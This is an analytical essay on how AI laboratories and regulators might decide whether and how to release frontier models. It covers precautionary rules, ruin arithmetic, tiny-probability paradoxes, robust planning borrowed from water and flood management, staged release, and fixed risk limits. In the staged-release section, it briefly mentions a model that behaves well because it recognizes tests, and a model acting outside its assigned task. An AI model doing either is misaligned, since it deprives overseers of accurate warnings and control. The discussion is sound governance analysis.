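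A decision-maker may focus on bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude, risk avoidance, from aversion to ambiguity. The difference matters to a laboratory considering more research. A more precise estimate of the probability can remove an objection based on ambiguity, but it will not change the mind of someone who refuses a known 0.1% chance of a million deaths.

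Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it", which is hard to reconcile with his example of a society that spends everything on the wrong danger.

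### Ruin and repeated releases

A risk that is acceptable once may be unacceptable as a habit. If each release has an independent probability r of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − r)^n:

| Risk per release | 10 releases | 50 releases | 200 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

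In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their version of precaution on the arithmetic of repeated risks. They define ruin as a loss from which a system can't recover, such as a gambler running out of money or a species dying out. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so they argue that society should treat every genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They also count ruin as infinitely bad because it lasts forever, which would make any benefit irrelevant. The argument from repetition is better, because treating a loss as infinite leads to absurd choices, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

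Repetition doesn't make ruin certain if the risk falls fast enough. If the first release carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. The total is also lower when releases share the same possible cause of failure. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a common design has a fatal flaw, and that the flaw would appear immediately. If the first release goes well, later ones add no risk, and the total stays at 1%. But a laboratory can't count on this, because each new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked. Taleb and colleagues compare people who infer safety from a few good results to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe after surviving one round.

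This arithmetic is most useful for setting a limit on a whole series of releases. To keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1% over 50 independent releases, the risk per release has to average about 0.02% or less. Maximizing expected value sets no such limit. At p = 0.15%, it favors general release, which is worth $25 billion on average. Fifty such releases would gain an average of $1.25 trillion and carry a 7% chance of at least one catastrophe. A government that would reject all 50 releases if a company proposed them together should not approve them one at a time.

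Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power because the harm is local and well studied. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. By this standard, the catastrophe in the release example is not ruin, since a million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the world's population and humanity would recover. Extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be ruin.

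Modified crops also show a weakness of the ruin rule. Farmers have grown them on a large scale since the 1990s without a global disaster, and Sunstein thinks they now look "badly out of date" as a case for precaution. Taleb and colleagues maintain that a change to a whole system must go without harm for a very long time before that record counts as evidence of safety. But if three decades are not enough, a regulator who follows the rule may never see enough evidence to lift the limits.

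### The risks of withholding

The main objection to strong precaution is that it can also cause harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong principle forbids everything, including inaction, because every option creates some risk. Withholding a model can delay medical advances or leave its users to a less careful rival. Suppose that p, the risk from general release, is 0.4%, and that the laboratory withholds its model. Suppose also that this creates a 50% chance that a rival, which would otherwise have stayed out of the market, releases a model with a 1% risk. Withholding then leads to a 0.5% risk, which is higher than the risk from general release.

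Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle doesn't stop people from taking ordinary risks. People can still cross the road, for example, because they can look first and one pedestrian's death doesn't kill everyone else. This answers the objection that the principle would prevent all action, but it doesn't help when both releasing something and withholding it could lead to ruin. They also dismiss the argument that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent hunger, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

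They argue more usefully that traditional vitamin fortification can treat the same vitamin A deficiency as golden rice, which scientists engineered for that purpose, without the unknown risks. A regulator can likewise ask whether a safer alternative to an AI model would provide similar benefits. If a narrow medical model would provide most of the health benefits of a general model, those benefits are a weak reason to release the general model, which could also help someone design a pathogen.

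Another reply is that a delay does less harm than a permanent ban. Suppose general release would save 4,000 lives a year through better medicine, and that the danger comes with the release itself, whenever it happens. A one-year delay would then lose 4,000 lives. On average, it would save more lives than it loses only if the laboratory used the year to lower the probability of a million deaths by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is impossible if that probability is already below 0.4%.

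The philosopher Daniel Steel has turned the objection into a test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2014 version of the precautionary principle requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning both consistent (the same principle doesn't also forbid them) and efficient (a less burdensome precaution wouldn't suffice). A rule against anything that could conceivably contribute to a million deaths is inconsistent, because withholding an AI system could conceivably do so too, by leaving power grids without a defense against attack. The regulator could make the rule consistent by acting only on threats supported by a detailed scenario, provided that no such scenario exists for withholding.

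Steel recommends starting with a safety target. Suppose the target is a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% a year, and p is 0.4%. Restricted release lowers the chance to 0.08% and gives up $15 billion of benefit. Withholding also meets the target but gives up $40 billion, so restricted release is the efficient choice. This rule is much more helpful than a general instruction to be careful. But someone has to choose the target, and checking whether an option meets it requires an estimate of p, so the rule depends on some of the same disputed numbers as expected value.

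### The dispute over frontier AI

Some of the best-known calls for precaution about the most capable AI systems have concerned their development, before any release. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from 2025, proposes that governments enforce limits together.

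The statement resembles the Wingspread version because it would require developers to show that their work is safe. Its standard of proof is very demanding. Estimates of the danger from AI range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, so consensus is unlikely to come soon, and the ban could last for decades. Supporters can reply that superintelligence could cause ruin in Taleb's sense, and that this disagreement among experts is a reason to wait.

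Opponents emphasize the downsides of precaution. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments can keep AI out of dangerous hands, and they argue that trying to do so would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They would rather strengthen society's defenses. Their argument relies partly on AI spreading through the economy over decades, which would leave time to build those defenses.

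Anthropic's 2026 argument that less careful rivals would set the pace is a reasonable objection to one company pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds those rivals. Such an agreement would be far harder to reach and enforce.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Even without an added precautionary rule, expected value reasoning can recommend extreme decisions if the possible outcomes are large enough. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, attributes to Nick Bostrom and earlier informal discussions. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over a little money. He is almost certainly lying. But if utility has no upper limit, and you assign some tiny probability to his being able to deliver any number of days, he can promise enough of them that paying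 him has the higher expected utility.

A critic could use expected value reasoning to block a release by claiming that the model has a one in 10^20 chance of preventing 10^30 future lives, an expected loss of ten billion lives. A supporter could answer that the model has a one in 10^20 chance of making 10^31 future lives possible, an expected gain of 100 billion. The supporter would win, even though neither of them has any evidence.

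Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this problem is hard to escape. They imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years and has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

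A theory that recommends every trade is reckless, because it gives up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a larger one. If it rejects a trade at some point, it is timid, because no increase in the prize can then make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises for harms. A negatively reckless theory recommends many years of certain suffering over a tiny chance of vastly more.

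Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has odd results, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of starting, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of the cases where it starts, it will save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer then repeats the change, each time multiplying the usual number of lives by ten and subtracting one life from the bad case. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may prefer the original machine, even though each change looked like an improvement.

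Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion. In his main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favors the research even if the chance is one in 10^100. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. He also argues that the alternatives are worse, because they can make the right choice depend on things it can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

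These arguments show that every general theory has an unwelcome consequence, but not that anyone can tell a one in 10^100 chance from a one in 10^90 chance, which applying a reckless theory would require. The paradox doesn't arise in most release decisions if the analyst counts only people now alive. A catastrophe can kill at most about eight billion of them, so if every death counts equally, a chance of extinction below one in eight billion can never outweigh one certain death. The paradox becomes a practical problem when the analyst also counts an enormous number of future lives.

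### Where to put a cut-off

The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, because maximizing expected utility can leave them needlessly poor or close to death. The idea dates to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Kosonen lists several suggested cut-offs. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore that danger. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion and thinks people may reasonably differ on the cut-off.

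Neither extreme cut-off works well for a release decision. Assume the catastrophe is extinction, valued at a loss of $80 quadrillion for the people now alive. A probability just under Buffon's cut-off then gives an expected loss of nearly $8 trillion, which his rule would ignore. At Monton's cut-off the expected loss is $40, so his rule would never affect the decision unless the analyst gave enormous weight to future generations.

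Buffon's reasoning also fails for repeated risks. A one in 10,000 daily chance of death adds up to 3.6% over a year. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on a forum about effective giving, makes a similar point about seatbelts. One trip without a seatbelt is very unlikely to kill anyone, but a lifetime of such trips is much riskier, which is a good reason to wear one.

Regulators would have the same problem with releases. With a cut-off of 0.01%, they would ignore a 0.009% risk from each of 20 releases, though the combined risk is about 0.18%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, ignoring the risk hardly matters, because each release has an expected loss of $0.9 billion and a benefit of $40 billion. If the catastrophe would cause extinction, the regulators would be ignoring an expected loss of $7.2 trillion per release.

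An analyst can also make a large risk disappear by dividing it finely. Suppose p is 0.4%, made up of 50 equally likely scenarios that differ in the pathogen, the place and the month. Each has a probability of 0.008%, so a rule that ignores anything below 0.01% removes them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring improbable possibilities can't avoid depending on how people divide them up. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that a rule needs some way to separate the cases that matter from those it was supposed to exclude, so the analyst can't simply keep every lottery whose outcomes are all improbable.

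Rules for ignoring remote risks also fail when a risk is divided among many people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of injury is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit someone. Similarly, a model that gives each of 100 million users a one in 100,000 chance of death will kill about 1,000 of them.

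Tail discounting avoids some of these problems. It ranks all the outcomes of an option from worst to best and uses the most extreme ones at each end only to break ties. Splitting a catastrophe into 50 scenarios then makes no difference, because they all remain at the bad end of the ranking. But like value at risk, this rule can neglect catastrophes less likely than its cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, it would use a 0.9% chance of extinction only to break ties. Kosonen also shows that people who follow the rule can pay for something they could have kept for free. And a regulator would still have to decide whether to add up the risk over one release, one company's releases or the whole industry's.

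### When each rule is usable

A rule that avoids disputed probabilities still needs facts about the release, and people can misuse it when those facts are missing. The table lists what each rule requires and a sign that someone is applying it badly:

| Rule | Gives usable advice when | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rio-style precaution | A safeguard is cheap and uncertainty is the only argument against it | Nobody has estimated what the safeguard costs |
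| Gardiner's conditions | Society can easily do without the benefits, and withholding has no comparable worst case | The analyst lists worst cases only for release |
| Steel's proportionality | Several precautions could meet an agreed safety target | The rule would also forbid the precaution it recommends |
| Ruin argument | The harm could be worldwide and permanent, and developers will keep taking the risk | Someone applies it to a disaster from which the world would recover |
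| Probability cut-off | Everything below the cut-off adds up to a negligible expected loss | The result changes when the analyst merges scenarios or releases |

A laboratory could invent remote scenarios forever, so it needs a rule for when to ignore them. A cut-off based on total expected loss is safer than one based on the probability of each scenario. Suppose the laboratory ignores scenarios only while their combined expected loss is below $100 million, or 0.25% of the benefit of general release. It could then ignore scenarios that each kill a million people if their combined probability was below 0.001%. For extinction scenarios, the combined probability would have to be below one in 800 million. No safety argument about a new model is reliable enough to support a figure that low, so the laboratory would have to keep any credible extinction scenario in its analysis.

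## Robust methods from climate policy, applied to staged release

The rules so far have mostly treated a release as a single choice based on the evidence at hand. Climate planners also face disputed probabilities, but they manage reservoirs and sea walls over many decades, so they can start with one plan, watch what happens and change it. They look for a plan that does acceptably in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best for the most likely one. A laboratory that widens access to a model in stages could try the same approach.

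### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making grew out of work at the research institute RAND, including Lempert, Popper and Bankes's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They replaced the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests in many different futures. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast. The method has five steps:

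1. Analysts and decision-makers list the options, the uncertain factors, the measures of success, and the models that connect them.
2. A computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. The analysts look for the conditions under which an option fails. An algorithm searches for a short description, such as "low rainfall and high demand", that fits most of the failures and few of the successes.
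4. They revise the option so that it survives those conditions, often by adding a measure that starts only if a warning sign appears, and then test it again.
5. They show what each option gives up in some futures to do better in others, and the decision-makers choose.

Some studies compare options by minimax regret, and others count the futures in which an option misses a fixed target. Both kinds of study introduce probabilities late in the process. People who disagree about how likely a drought is may still agree that a plan fails only in a severe one, and can then discuss whether such a drought is plausible. The switching points in the release example are a simple version of this. Restricted release is best when p is between about 0.19% and 1.25%, and people can agree on that range without agreeing on p. When several factors are uncertain at once, the analysis requires a computer.

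### A water plan for southern California

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a complete case involving the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for a fast-growing part of southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work in the climate it was used to but had not tested it in a drier one.

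RAND researchers simulated the plan to 2040 in 200 futures, all with declining rainfall. They varied the climate, the pace of the recycling program, the price of imported water and other factors. They counted the plan as failing if supplying water and covering shortages together cost more than $3.75 billion, about 20% above what the agency expected. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

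Failure was likely when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin, all at the same time. The researchers then tested eight alternatives. Four added measures immediately and made no later changes. The other four also monitored the gap between supply and demand, and added more measures if its five-year average fell below a set level.

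Letting the original plan update in this way cut failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every extra measure at the start removed almost all of them. But Uncertain Futures, a website about such methods, describes the opposite danger, that the agency would have paid for water it didn't need if the climate turned wetter and recycling went well. Updating the plan avoids some of that waste because the agency buys extra protection only when there are signs that it's needed.

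The agency used the results to argue for the more aggressive measures. The agency was lucky that local water was likely to be cheaper than imports, so acting early also saved money. An AI laboratory has a harder choice, because restricting the model in the release example gives up $15 billion of benefit.

### What the method did for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people. For a study finished in 2012, seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, tested the river's management in 23,508 futures. They found that water supplies in the lower part of the basin were at risk if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land with a foot of water.)

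The flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record. The Interior Department (2026) reported that the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were at record lows in August 2026. The study had identified the danger correctly, but the states and the government did not do enough about it. Even when a stress test shows where a plan fails, people may not agree on who should pay to fix it.

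The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) applies the method again, to the rules that will replace those expiring this year. It says that earlier projections based on probabilities did not convey the risks and contributed to the lack of protection. The new analysis tested each option against 400 futures and looked for the average flow at which Lake Powell would probably fall below a critical level at least once in ten years. That level is slightly above the minimum the dam needs to generate power.

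One option with fairly small cuts in water deliveries fails if the flow averages 11.9 million acre-feet or less, which is about the river's recent flow. The government's preferred option fails at about 10.1 million. The most protective option fails only at 8.1 million, but it requires large cuts. In the driest futures, even the three most protective options leave Lake Mead below its own critical level about half the time.

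The government adopted its preferred option on August 21. The option sets limits for ten years, and officials will write new operating rules within those limits about every two years. This is a sensible way to manage a river whose future nobody can predict, though the government also chose it partly because the states failed to agree on longer-lasting rules.

### Triggers and lead times on the Thames

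A plan that changes in response to warning signs has to change early enough. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method for this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out under what conditions each measure will stop being good enough and which measures could replace it. They then draw the possible sequences like the lines on a subway map, with stations where the plan can switch lines. For each switch they choose a sign to monitor and a trigger, the value of that sign at which work on the next measure must begin.

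The trigger depends on the lead time, which is how long the next measure takes to plan and build:

trigger = limit − rate of change × lead time

Suppose a flood barrier can cope with 50 centimeters of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by one centimeter a year, and a replacement takes 30 years. Work on the replacement has to begin by the time the sea has risen 20 centimeters. If the rate could increase to 1.5 centimeters a year, work has to begin by the time the sea has risen five centimeters.

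London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is the best-known example of this approach. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, and related defenses protect more than 1.4 million people from tidal floods. The 2012 plan set out improvements to the existing defenses and left the choice of a long-term solution, including any replacement, until later. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes a review of ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and the number of people and properties on the floodplain.

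The sea had risen about as fast as the planners expected, so they saw no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier. But according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the walls upstream would need raising sooner. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
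|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the long-term solution | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |

If the planners had looked only at the rate of sea-level rise, they would have had no reason to make any of these changes. The last two give people more time to prepare. AI laboratories risk a similar oversight because they mostly monitor what their models can do. A laboratory could track a model's hacking skill perfectly and still act too late if hospitals and power companies take longer than expected to repair their software.

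The same formula works for capability thresholds. Suppose a laboratory needs stronger security before its models score 85% on some test, and the security takes six months to build. If scores are rising by three points a month, the laboratory has to start building when they reach 67%. If scores are rising by six points a month, it has to start at 49%. The estimate of how fast models are improving therefore matters as much as the threshold.

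### How wrong a best guess can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way to choose an option without probabilities. It starts with a best guess and measures how wrong the guess could be before an option misses a minimum requirement. If U(α) is the set of all values within a distance α of the guess, then

robustness of an option = the largest α for which its worst result in U(α) still meets the requirement

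In the release example, suppose the best guess for p is 0.05% and the laboratory requires an expected net benefit of at least $10 billion. General release meets this requirement up to p = 0.3%, six times the guess. Restricted release meets it up to p = 0.75%, fifteen times the guess, so it is more robust. Withholding never meets it. Requiring a larger benefit leaves less room for error. At $30 billion, only general release can qualify, and only up to p = 0.1%.

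Supporters of info-gap decision theory recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the best guess may be far from the truth. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that its robustness measure still depends on the failure nearest to that guess. He also points out that the measure is a form of maximin applied only to the area around the guess.

A simple case supports him. Suppose the laboratory can choose only between general release and withholding, and accepts either option if it is worth at most $20 billion less than the other. General release is then acceptable for any p up to 0.6%, and withholding for any p of at least 0.2%. If the best guess is 0.3%, it can be wrong by 0.3 percentage points before general release becomes unacceptable, but by only 0.1 before withholding does, so info-gap theory favors general release. If the best guess is 0.5%, the theory favors withholding. General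 release would be $160 billion worse than withholding at p = 2%, but this does not affect the score in either case.

Defenders reply that α has no upper limit, so the theory doesn't assume that the truth is close to the guess. They are correct, but the score still doesn't reflect anything beyond the first failure. Robust decision making has an advantage here because it tests options across the whole range, although someone has to choose that range.

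### The value of being able to turn back

Staged release is attractive partly because a laboratory can stop partway. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if people will learn more later, an irreversible action has a hidden downside because it prevents them from acting on what they learn. For example, people who are unsure how valuable a wild valley is can wait to find out before building a dam that would destroy it permanently. The value of keeping the choice open, now usually called option value, exists even for people who don't mind risk.

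The irreversible step in releasing a model is publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. A laboratory that keeps the weights on its own servers can still cut off access.

Suppose the release example lasts two years, and there is a 90% chance that p is 0.01% a year and a 10% chance that it is 1.5%. The average is 0.159%, so general release is the best choice for a single year. Suppose also that the laboratory will learn the true value after the first year. If p turns out to be 0.01%, general release is worth $39 billion in the second year. If it is 1.5%, the laboratory should withdraw the model. The expected net benefits, in billions of dollars, are:

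| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 24.1 | 24.1 | 48.2 |
| Restricted release, then decide | 21.8 | 35.1 | 56.9 |
| General release from the laboratory's servers, then decide | 24.1 | 35.1 | 59.2 |

Being able to withdraw the model is worth $11 billion. If general release means publishing the weights, the laboratory should start with restricted release, even though that is the worse option for the first year alone. But if the laboratory learned nothing, starting with restricted release would lose about $2 billion compared with publishing immediately. Restricted release is the better start if the chance of learning the true value of p within the year is above about 21%.

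Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, starting where the potential damage is smallest, and typically to speed up later.

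They also found that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves quickly also becomes dangerous quickly, so it is worth learning more before relying on it. This is a good answer to the claim that rapid progress always strengthens the case against delay, but it depends on the damage growing as the technology improves.

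In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they might cause. A uniform tax on its use helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries. A staged release could account for this by gradually expanding what the technology may be used for, as well as who may use it. For example, a laboratory could let everyone use its AI model for office work but let only vetted scientists use it for virology.

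A period without disasters is stronger evidence of safety when a dangerous technology would be likely to cause one quickly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous. If a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster each year, two years without one lower the 20% to about 6%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the same two years lower it only to 19.7%. A laboratory worried about a rare catastrophe therefore learns almost nothing from a few quiet years, and has to look for smaller and more frequent warning signs.

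### A staged release, worked through

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, publishing a larger version each time. It published the largest after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. But it had not stated in advance how much misuse would stop the next stage. Robust methods would mainly add such a threshold.

Suppose the laboratory in the release example gives its model to vetted users for three months and then to everyone for the other nine. If it sees a serious warning sign, it returns to vetted users for the rest of the year. Until it has confirmed the sign and changed who has access, the original schedule continues. Three factors are uncertain:

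- p is 0.05%, 0.5% or 1%.
- The warning sign appears one, four or ten months after the first release. If p is 0.05%, it is a false alarm.
- The laboratory takes two weeks, three months or six months to act on it.

These combine to give 27 futures. The plan fails in a future if its expected net benefit over the year is below zero. Benefits and risks build up evenly through the year, at the rates for general and restricted release.

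The staged plan fails in 11 of the 27 futures. The simplest description of the failures is p = 1%, which fits eight of the 11. The plan succeeds in only one of the nine futures with that value, the one in which the sign appears after a month and the laboratory acts within two weeks. The other three failures have p = 0.5% and a sign that appears only after ten months.

These results suggest two revisions. The laboratory could keep the model with vetted users for six months instead of three, and it could rehearse cutting off access so that it always takes two weeks. The next table compares the plans. Its last column assumes that p is 0.05% and that there is no false alarm:

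| Plan | Futures in which it fails | Net benefit if the model is fairly safe ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| General release from the start | 18 of 27 | 35 |
| Three months restricted, then general whatever happens | 18 of 27 | 32.3 |
| Three months restricted, with a response to warnings | 11 of 27 | 32.3 |
| Six months restricted, with a response to warnings | 6 of 27 | 29.5 |
| Six months restricted, with a two-week response | 3 of 27 | 29.5 |
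| Restricted all year | 0 of 27 | 24 |

A staged release without a response to warnings fails as often as an immediate general release, so the stages help only if the laboratory is prepared to stop. The two-week response halves the remaining failures at no cost in the table, so the laboratory should rehearse it unless the rehearsal is very expensive. A faster response can't prevent the last three failures, which all have p = 1% and a late warning. To prevent those, the laboratory would have to find the warning signs earlier or keep the model restricted all year, which costs another $5.5 billion if the model is fairly safe.

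A real plan would need several warning signs, each with its own response. The following are examples, and the times are rough guesses:

| Warning sign | Response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the safeguards on a dangerous task | Delay the next stage until the laboratory has fixed the flaw | Weeks |
| Several accounts seriously attempt the same kind of attack | Return to vetted users | Weeks to notice the pattern, hours to cut off access |
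| The model acts outside its assigned task | Switch off the tools it used | Hours |
| The model finds software flaws faster than others can repair them | Keep the model with defenders until the repairs are done | Months |

For the last sign, the laboratory has to set the trigger well below the dangerous level of skill, as the Thames planners do with their walls. It should also decide before the release who can order a halt, because otherwise meetings may take up most of the months it needs to act.

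No one appears to have published an analysis of this kind for a real frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues write that the suitability of robust decision making for such models is largely untested. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't base policies on a single forecast of AI progress. It proposes a model of adaptive governance but doesn't test it on real cases.

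### Where a model differs from a river

The methods rely on being able to change course. If the laboratory in the illustration published the weights after three months, it could not withdraw them in response to a later warning, and the plan would fail in 18 of the 27 futures instead of 11. Theft of the weights could have the same effect. Publishing weights should therefore be the last stage of any release, and a laboratory that can't protect its weights should not count on being able to stop the release.

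Another difference is that attackers, unlike rivers, adapt to the defenses against them. They share methods that work and drop those that don't, so a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts in the first month may stop far fewer by the sixth. Attackers are also unlikely to be among the vetted users in the first stage, so a lack of incidents in that stage is weak evidence about what will happen when everyone has access. The laboratory can partly correct for this by paying skilled testers to attack the model throughout the restricted stage, and by including in its analysis futures in which the safeguards become less effective over time.

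Warnings may also come too late. The sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build a wall, and tide gauges have recorded its level for more than a century. But an AI model's dangerous abilities may become apparent only when someone combines it with a new tool, and someone using it to prepare a biological weapon has reason to hide. A model that behaves well because it recognizes tests would produce no useful warning. In such cases a staged plan is no safer than its first stage, so the laboratory should begin that stage only if it would accept the risk even if it learned nothing.

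Planners also know much more about how rivers work than anyone knows about how releasing a model leads to harm. The Colorado studies used a detailed simulation of the river, its reservoirs and the rules for operating them. No comparable simulation connects a model's test scores to attacks and deaths. The staged-release illustration assumes that risk builds up evenly through the year. If most of the danger came in the first week of general release, before anyone could respond, the plan would fail much more often.

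Even with a good simulation, someone has to choose which futures to simulate. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the agency chose the 400 futures for its draft analysis of the Colorado River. It used 200 from three existing sets and selected 200 more that differed as much as possible from those and from one another. Before selecting from one large set of 5,600 futures, it removed 996 because they were suspiciously wet.

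These choices are reasonable, but they mean the share of futures in which a plan succeeds is not its probability of success. Half of the 400 futures had an average flow above 13 million acre-feet a year, but the actual average from 2000 to 2024 was 12.4 million. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported that some experts thought the flow estimates didn't allow for enough drying.

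AI laboratories have even more freedom in choosing which futures to test because they have no century of measurements to check those futures against. In the illustration, restricting the model all year never fails. Adding p = 2% brings the list to 36 futures, and this plan fails in nine of them. Every other kind of release fails in those nine too, and only withholding the model passes in all 36. Outside experts should therefore be able to add futures before the laboratory runs the test, for the same reason that an outside body should set the range of probabilities for maxmin.

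## Fixed risk limits, safety cases and the law

Under American negligence law, courts weigh each case separately. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the possible damage multiplied by the probability of that damage. The switching points in the release example are calculated the same way. Many safety regulators instead decide in advance how often a certain kind of accident may happen, and refuse to allow anything that would exceed this limit, however valuable it is. They still have to weigh harms against benefits when they set the limit, but they do so before a company has a finished product to defend.

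This order is normal in risk management. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard process in which an organization chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies and measures the risks. A fixed limit also removes one way to manipulate the answer, which is to overstate the benefits. In the release example, general release brings $15 billion more benefit than restricted release. If a laboratory claimed the difference was $30 billion, the highest p at which general release looks best would double, from about 0.19% to 0.375%. With a fixed limit of 0.1%, the claim would not change the decision.

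### Limits for aircraft, reactors and factories

| Field | Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| British industry | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per site per year |

A catastrophic failure condition is a fault that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Regulators worked out the limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for one serious accident in ten million flight hours from all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft could have about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, so they set the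 limit for each at one in a billion flight hours.

Core damage means that a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt or break up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 as a benchmark, and international advisers recommend one in 100,000 for new designs. The UK Health and Safety Executive set the third limit and regards any frequency above it as intolerable.

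The limits are closer together than they look, mostly because the one-in-a-billion aviation limit applies to each fault per flight hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets that limit for all hundred faults has about a one in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic failure each year.

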